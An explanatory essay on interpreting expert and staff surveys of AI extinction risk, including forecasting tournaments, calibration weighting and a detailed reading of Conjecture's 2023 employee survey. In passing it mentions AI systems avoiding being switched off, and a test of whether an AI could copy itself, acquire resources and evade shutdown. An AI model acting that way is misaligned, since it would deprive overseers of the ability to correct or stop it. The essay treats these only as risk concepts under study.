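(29 × 3% + 88 × 0.38%) / 117 = 1.0%

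If the organisers had recruited 88 AI experts and 29 superforecasters with the same medians, the result would have been 2.4%. Everyone's beliefs are the same in all three calculations. The median of all 117 answers might not match any of the three results, but it would also depend on how many people of each kind the organisers recruited.

The same thing can happen in a staff survey. Suppose an organisation has 12 safety researchers whose estimates average 40% and eight operations staff whose estimates average 10%. The mean for all 20 is 28%. Over the next year the organisation hires 12 more operations staff, who also average 10%, and the mean falls to about 21%. Nobody has changed their answer, but readers could easily conclude that the staff have become less worried.

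### The first accuracy check

By 2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own field were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Superforecasters and experts both did much better than educated members of the public.

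Both groups had badly underestimated AI progress. On four questions, they had given these probabilities to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

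The experts had given each of the four outcomes two to four times the probability that superforecasters had. These outcomes are closer to one test than to four independent ones, because faster-than-expected progress in language models raised every score. Counting them as one test with an average ratio favours the experts by only about 3 to 1. If the outcomes were independent, multiplying the four ratios would favour the experts by about 65 to 1.

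The experts still only tied overall, partly because they had done worse on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the experts had forecast $3.50 and the superforecasters $4.50. The experts' forecast of how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air was almost twice the superforecasters' forecast, and both were far too high. The experts on AI and on climate were different people, but both groups expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which helped their accuracy on AI, where progress was fast, and hurt it on climate technology.

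### What short-term accuracy says about extinction

The institute also checked whether the more accurate participants had given higher or lower estimates of long-term risk. All the correlations were close to zero, so a reader can't use this check to choose between 3% and 0.38%.

This was predictable from the forecasts. Before the results came in, Karger told Luisa Rodriguez in an interview that the organisers had compared the third of participants most worried about AI with the third least worried, and had found hardly any short-run questions on which the two groups' medians differed much. Two people who make the same forecasts for 2024 get the same score, even if one puts the chance of extinction at 20% and the other at 0.01%. In terms of Farah and Greg's steps, test scores and training costs are evidence about when advanced AI will arrive, but they provide very little evidence about whether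 anyone will be able to control it.

Individual forecasters failed to beat two very simple methods on these 38 short-term questions. One method assumed that nothing would change, and the other assumed that current trends would continue. Someone who assumes that nothing ever changes will also give extinction a probability of zero, and doing well on short-term questions would be a poor reason to believe that estimate.

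The institute expects to learn more in 2030, when the next group of questions resolves. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. If he says so, readers will have good reason to trust the experts more about timing. They will have somewhat weaker reason to trust the experts more about extinction, because participants who agreed about timing still disagreed about the danger.

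### Familiarity with safety arguments

AI researchers differ greatly in how much they know about the arguments for AI risk. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field asked 111 of them how well they knew certain terms from machine learning and from AI safety. One was instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate aims, such as avoiding being switched off. Only 21% knew it well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it. (The paper's abstract mistakenly says that only 21% had heard of it.)

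Respondents who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to agree that people overstate catastrophic risks from AI. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounted for about 5% of the variation in their answers. Among respondents familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% thought that we could always just turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

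Field suggests that some scepticism may come from not knowing the research. This is plausible, because people can't be persuaded by an argument they have never heard. But people who are already worried may also be more likely to seek out the research and learn its vocabulary. People who know the terms of astrology probably believe in it more than others do, and people who know the terms of epidemiology probably worry more about epidemics. Surveys would show the same kind of correlation in both cases, although only epidemiologists have good evidence.

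Field's results also allow the opposite argument. The most worried respondents knew slightly less about standard machine learning, so a sceptic could say that worry comes from not understanding how AI works. Both arguments rest on correlations and call for equal caution.

A few safety researchers may also account for much of the correlation. They made up 9% of respondents, about ten people at most, and most came from a single fellowship programme. On the question about overstated risks, they were about 1.5 standard deviations more worried than the other respondents. If their familiarity with instrumental convergence was also 1.5 standard deviations higher, this group alone would produce a correlation of about −0.19, even if familiarity and worry were unrelated among everyone else. Field could check this by recalculating the correlation without them.

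Field tested whether reading about AI risk changes people's opinions by randomly assigning respondents to read one of four short texts. Two were about the dangers of advanced AI, one was an older warning that focused on other technologies, and one was a news article that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. Opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but not by enough to rule out chance. This is evidence against the idea that a few minutes with the right text is enough to persuade sceptics. However, Field didn't test the effect of longer study, and with 87 people split across four texts, the experiment would probably have missed a modest effect.

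### Sceptics and worried experts working together

After the tournament, its organisers wondered whether people had failed to agree because they had not understood each other. In April and May 2023 they ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The Forecasting Research Institute published the results in 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*.

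The organisers recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 worried experts. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and other effective altruists had recommended the worried experts. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. By the end, members of each group could summarise the other's arguments well. But the sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 had risen only from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's had fallen from 25% to 20%. That fall was not all due to persuasion, since three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public had started paying attention to AI risk.

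The organisers chose people because they disagreed strongly, so the results don't show that ordinary colleagues would be equally hard to persuade. But the results do make it unlikely that a few more hours of discussion would have led the tournament's groups to agree.

Participants also looked for cruxes, meaning events by 2030 that would change their minds about the risk by 2100. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For a typical pair of one sceptic and one worried participant, learning the answer would be expected to narrow their 22.7-point gap by only about 1.2 points.

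The sceptics expected to learn so little because they thought the event that would change their minds was very unlikely. They gave it about a 1% chance, and said that it would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. A person's current estimate must equal the average of their estimates for the two possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each outcome is, so if the event doesn't happen, the sceptics' estimate should fall only slightly, to about 0.09%.

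The two groups were much closer when they considered the next thousand years. The worried group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics a 30% chance, to a broader set of bad outcomes that included extinction, the loss of half the population and very low human wellbeing. Both groups also thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people at almost all economically important mental work by 2100. But the worried group's median estimate of when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. These 22 people could therefore look almost unanimous in a survey that asked about the broader outcomes without a deadline, but their answers would differ by a factor of more than 150 if the deadline were 2100.

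Some of the disagreement was about how to reason. The sceptics started from the fact that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long theoretical arguments. The worried participants started from what has happened to other large mammals since humans arrived. Nobody can tell which starting point is better just by knowing more about AI. The sceptics also didn't think that a small probability meant a small problem, and one wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

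### Weighting people by their record

An analyst can give more weight to people who have answered similar questions well, whatever their profession. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed the best-known method of this kind and described it in his 1991 book *Experts in Uncertainty*. Risk analysts have used it to assess risks such as nuclear accidents and volcanic eruptions.

Each expert answers the questions of interest and some test questions, often about ten, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon know. For each question, the expert gives three numbers: a low one that the true value has a 5% chance of being below, a middle one it is equally likely to be above or below, and a high one it has a 5% chance of being above. These numbers divide the possible values into four ranges, which should contain the true value 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time.

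The analyst then calculates a calibration score, which is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly by chance. With N test questions, pᵢ for the expected share of true values in each range and sᵢ for the observed share, the calculation starts from:

D = 2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

A larger D means a worse match. The score is the probability that a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom exceeds D. Suppose that over ten questions the true answer falls into Hana's four ranges 1, 4, 4 and 1 times. Her D is 0.9 and her score is 0.83. Ivan's counts are 4, 3, 2 and 1, so his D is 12.3 and his score is 0.006. The analyst multiplies each score by a measure of how narrow the expert's ranges are, because a person can be well calibrated by giving uselessly wide ranges. If Hana's and Ivan's ranges are equally narrow, she gets about 130 times his weight. Analysts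 can also set a minimum score, below which an expert gets no weight.

The method works best when the test questions resemble the real one, and no test question closely resembles one about extinction. It also scores people on how good their ranges for quantities are, whereas people answering a survey on AI risk usually give the probability of a single event. An analyst could test people on forecasts of AI progress instead, but the result would then depend largely on which questions the analyst chose.

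In the tournament, the combined figure for extinction depends on which questions are used, even under a simpler rule that weights each group by its accuracy. The groups were about equally accurate across all 38 resolved questions, so they would get similar weights and the combined figure would be about 1.7%. Weighting the groups only by the probabilities they gave to the four AI outcomes in the table above would raise it to about 2.3% if the outcomes count as a single surprise, or 3.0% if they count as four independent tests. An analyst could defend any of these choices, and one with a preferred answer could pick the questions to match it.

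In a small organisation, the number of test questions matters more than the number of people. If 12 colleagues forecast how long a programming task the best AI system will be able to complete a year from now, all 12 forecasts will be judged against the same outcome. If AI improves unusually fast that year, the most optimistic person will look like the best forecaster, whether through skill or luck. Twenty questions on different subjects, such as AI capabilities, regulation, accidents and the results of safety research, would distinguish skill from luck much better. They would also show whether the colleagues who forecast AI progress well are equally good at forecasting how governments respond to it.

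## Reading one internal survey step by step

Readers of a staff survey usually have no forecasting record to help them judge the respondents. Conjecture published its employees' estimates of AI risk in May 2023, giving readers two questions, a chart for each, some summary figures and a list of caveats. That is enough to work out fairly precisely what the figures mean.

Conjecture is a London company that researches AI safety and develops AI products. Connor Leahy, its chief executive, co-founded it in 2022. In April 2023 Maris Sala surveyed the employees with two questions and received 23 responses. Sala asked how likely "human inability to control future advanced A.I. systems" was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Sala also asked how likely AI was to cause the same outcome in any way, and gave "people intentionally using AI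 systems in harmful ways" as an example.

| | Loss of control | AI in any way, misuse included |
|---|---|---|
| Number of answers | 22 | 22 |
| Median | 70% | 80% |
| Mean | 59% | 71% |
| Most common range | 60–80% | Over 80% |
| Answers below 10% | None | None |

### Event, deadline and safety work

Both questions cover permanent disempowerment as well as extinction, but Conjecture's title and chart captions mention only extinction. A journalist who copied a caption would report that the typical employee gave a 70% chance of everyone dying, but an employee who answered 70% could have meant 20% for extinction and 50% for disempowerment.

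Neither question had a deadline, which was the respondents' main complaint. Sala suspected that respondents had roughly this century in mind. The missing deadline probably matters less at Conjecture than elsewhere, because its staff expected AGI soon. All 18 people who answered a separate question about AGI gave it at least a 25% chance of existing by 2030, and at least half were 75% sure it would exist by 2039. If they expected any catastrophe to follow soon after AGI, a deadline of 2100 would have lowered most of their answers only slightly.

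The exception is the person who was 75% sure of AGI only by 2300, since their estimate could depend heavily on the deadline. But they may not have intended that date. Staff gave their dates by adjusting a curve on the screen, and Sala thought they had probably focused on the middle date without checking the outer ones.

Sala also wrote that the estimates take safety work into account, both Conjecture's and other people's, and expected higher figures without it. The 70% is therefore an estimate of the risk that remains despite that work. Since the risk without safety work can't exceed 100%, a respondent who answered 70% can't believe that the work lowers the risk by more than 30 percentage points.

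That is a gloomy view of the employer's chances, but the company had also been gloomy in public. In a review of its first eight months, Conjecture (2022) wrote that most of its efforts had made no meaningful progress on alignment and that "when measured against p(Doom), our efforts haven't cut it".

Neither question mentioned safety work, so some employees may have ignored it. Sala could have asked for another estimate that assumed all such work stopped. The difference between the two answers would have shown how much the staff thought their work and that of their colleagues elsewhere reduced the risk.

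### Who answered and who asked

Conjecture did not publish how many employees it invited, but company records allow a rough estimate of the response rate. Endole's company data page *Conjecture Ltd* lists 21 employees for 2024, four fewer than the 25 in 2023. With 25 employees, 23 responses would be a rate of 92%.

The true response rate may have been lower, because British companies normally report their average headcount for the year and this one was probably shrinking. Leahy (2024), in *Conjecture*, counted 20 people that February. If the staff had fallen steadily from 30 to 20 during 2023, the average would have been 25, but about 27 people would have worked there in April, making the response rate 85%. Even with 30 employees, it would be 77%, twice the rate in Bensinger's survey.

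Too few people are missing for non-response to explain the high figures. If the company had 25 employees, the mean for loss of control among all of them was between 52% and 64%, whatever the three missing people would have said. If it had 30, the mean was between 43% and 70%.

Hiring is a much more likely source of selection. In the post announcing the company, Conjecture (2022) wrote that "we default to short timelines", meaning it expected AGI soon. Five months before the survey, Leahy, Black and colleagues (2022) told applicants the same thing in *Conjecture Second Hiring Round*, so someone who thought AGI was a century away had little reason to apply.

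The staff had competing interests because they did safety research for a for-profit company whose investors presumably hoped for a return that a catastrophe would prevent.

Conjecture was surveying its own employees. Sala described individual employees' answers, so at least one person on the company's side saw the separate responses. Conjecture did not say whether the responses included names. Most staff presumably knew Leahy's opinion; a reader commenting on the results recalled that Leahy put the risk at about 90%.

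It is unclear how much that knowledge affected the answers. A commenter on *“Existential risk from AI” survey results* had not expected knowledge of the surveyor's views to matter much, and suspected that several small effects had added up. The same could be true at Conjecture, but hiring alone might produce a median of 70%.

### What staff saw beforehand

Sala showed employees a public forecast, the Metaculus median of 2031, only for the question about AGI dates. Sala thought it had probably anchored their answers, the most common of which were 2030 and 2035. The risk questions came with no forecast, so the Metaculus number is not a reason to dismiss the 70%.

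Some respondents may have remembered the 10% median from a question that AI Impacts asked researchers in 2022. Sala based the survey on earlier public surveys and prediction markets, and its question about loss of control closely matches the AI Impacts one. If that figure influenced anyone at Conjecture, it probably lowered their answer.

The similar wording also allows a fairly direct comparison. When AI Impacts asked its question again in October 2023, 51% of researchers answered 10% or more, compared with all 22 respondents at Conjecture. If those 22 people had been a random sample of AI Impacts' respondents, the chance of this would have been 0.51²², or about one in 2.7 million, so luck can't explain the difference between the two groups.

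### What the counts reveal

The mean for loss of control was 59%, 11 points below the median of 70%, which shows that the staff disagreed more than the median alone suggests. With 22 answers, the eleven highest must each be at least 70%, so they total at least 770 points. All 22 total about 22 × 59, or 1,298, which leaves the eleven lowest with an average of at most about 48%. If the upper half averaged 80%, the lower half averaged only about 38%.

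The number of answers is slightly puzzling. Sala reported that, of the 23 respondents, one rejected the premise and two answered only one of the two risk questions. If these were three different people and the first gave no figures, the charts should show either 21 answers each, or 20 in one and 22 in the other. Both show 22, which is possible only if the person who rejected the premise gave figures anyway or was one of the two who skipped a question.

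This matters for the statement that nobody answered below 10%. Someone who rejects the premise of a question about AI catastrophe may be the most sceptical person in the company. If that person gave no figure for loss of control but would have said 0% if pressed, including their answer would have lowered the minimum to 0% but the mean only from 59% to 56%.

In either case, only 21 people answered both questions. Each question also has one answer from a person who skipped the other, and that answer could be anywhere from 10% to 100%. The 12-point difference between the means is therefore not exactly the average probability those 21 people gave to misuse and other causes. Their average difference was between about 8 and 17 points.

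One of Sala's caveats appears to have the two questions reversed. Sala wrote that one employee had given the general question a higher probability than the narrower one about loss of control, probably through a misinterpretation. Those answers would be consistent, so the caveat makes sense only if the employee gave the higher probability to loss of control.

The means support this correction. If only one of the 21 people had given a higher answer to the general question, the mean would have risen by at most about 8 points, even if that person went from 10% to 100% and the two unmatched answers were as far apart as possible. It rose by 12, so several people must have given the general question a higher answer, and Sala can't have thought that all of them had misread it.

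### Three sentences about the result

The data support this sentence:

In April 2023, at least half of the Conjecture employees who gave a figure estimated at least a 70% chance that people would fail to control AI and that this would cause extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment.

This statement describes only the people who answered, the month they answered and the event in the question. The main doubt is whether they all understood the question the same way, since it gave no deadline and they had to assume their own. Because the response rate was high, "about half of Conjecture's employees" would probably be accurate too.

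They support this one only weakly:

> In 2023, people at organisations founded to reduce AI risk thought the risk was much higher than AI researchers in general did.

For a claim about organisations, the survey's 22 responses are a sample of one because they all come from the same organisation. Another organisation might have had a less worried chief executive or hired people with more varied views. In Bensinger's survey, MIRI staff gave much higher answers than people who named other employers. The claim is probably true, but the main evidence for it is that several surveys agree. This survey alone doesn't justify using Conjecture's 70% as the typical figure for such organisations.

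They do not support this one:

> There is a 70% chance that people will fail to control AI and that this will cause extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment.

The main reason, as one reader commented, is that the results would probably look much the same whether or not AI was that dangerous. Leahy founded Conjecture because he was very worried and expected AGI soon, and organisations tend to attract people who agree with their leaders. The reader added that similar figures from Facebook's AI staff would be much stronger evidence.

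Bayes' rule shows how large the difference could be. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that AI is extremely dangerous. If Conjecture's staff had a 95% chance of giving such high answers if AI was extremely dangerous, and a 90% chance otherwise, their survey should raise the reader's estimate only to about 10.5%. If Facebook's staff had a 20% chance of giving the same answers if AI was extremely dangerous, and a 2% chance otherwise, their survey should raise it to about 53%. These probabilities are invented, but they show why an unsurprising answer is weak evidence.

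The same reasoning does not suggest that the staff were wrong. Readers should keep roughly the estimate they had before seeing the survey, whether it was 5% or 70%. A large change over time would be more informative. If the same employees had answered 70% one year and 30% two years later, the company's original hiring choices could not easily explain the fall.

Another commenter doubted that the staff knew enough about the physical limits of computing, and thought the survey was informative only if they understood Landauer's limit (the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information) and possible ways around it. This standard is too strict, because a survey can show what people believe even if they have overlooked something. The objection is also more relevant to the AGI dates than to the risk questions, which had no deadline. Asking staff which arguments they had considered would have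 helped readers judge how seriously to take the objection.

### The case for publishing

Although the figures are weak evidence about the risk itself, the best reason for an organisation to publish them is that they show what its staff believe, which helps outsiders interpret what it does. According to Leahy, Conjecture had advised politicians and world leaders by early 2024. A minister who received such advice could learn from the survey that the company's warnings were not just its chief executive's opinion. The minister could also see that its staff were far more worried than most AI researchers, and ask for a second opinion.

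Knowing what staff believe can also make it easier to hold a company to its promises. In its review, Conjecture promised not to build, for its products, models more powerful than the best existing ones. If it had later broken that promise, anyone who had seen the survey could have asked why people who thought a catastrophe likely were helping to build such a model. Without the survey, the company could have replied that its staff no longer saw much danger.

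How the staff were hired hardly matters for this purpose. The case is even stronger for the companies that build the most advanced AI, because their decisions affect more people and their employees' beliefs are harder to guess.

Several readers welcomed the survey. One thought it important that people outside the AI safety community could see such results, and two hoped other organisations would follow the example. A commenter on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, which reports results from the Summit on Existential Security, also thought it was good to publish them, but warned readers about selection effects.

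When a company publishes its survey results, others may quote the figure as an estimate of the risk. Better reporting reduces this problem. In a small company, a chart can also expose the one person who disagrees, which is a reason to ask staff before the survey whether they agree to publication.

### What to publish

Anyone who surveys a small group should publish:

- **The wording.** This means the full text of each question, with any definitions, the deadline, and what respondents should assume about safety work and regulation.
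- **The numbers invited and replying.** Readers also need the number of answers to each question, and the reasons people gave for skipping one.
- **The anonymised answers.** A list of answers without names lets readers calculate any average and see clusters. If respondents answered two related questions, the list should keep each person's answers together.
- **Affiliations.** For a single employer, these could be teams or types of job. If a category contains only a few people, the organiser should merge it with another or give only a total.
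- **Material shown beforehand.** This includes forecasts, memos and earlier results, along with which questions they came before.
- **Independent impressions.** The organiser should ask for these separately from all-things-considered beliefs, and publish both.
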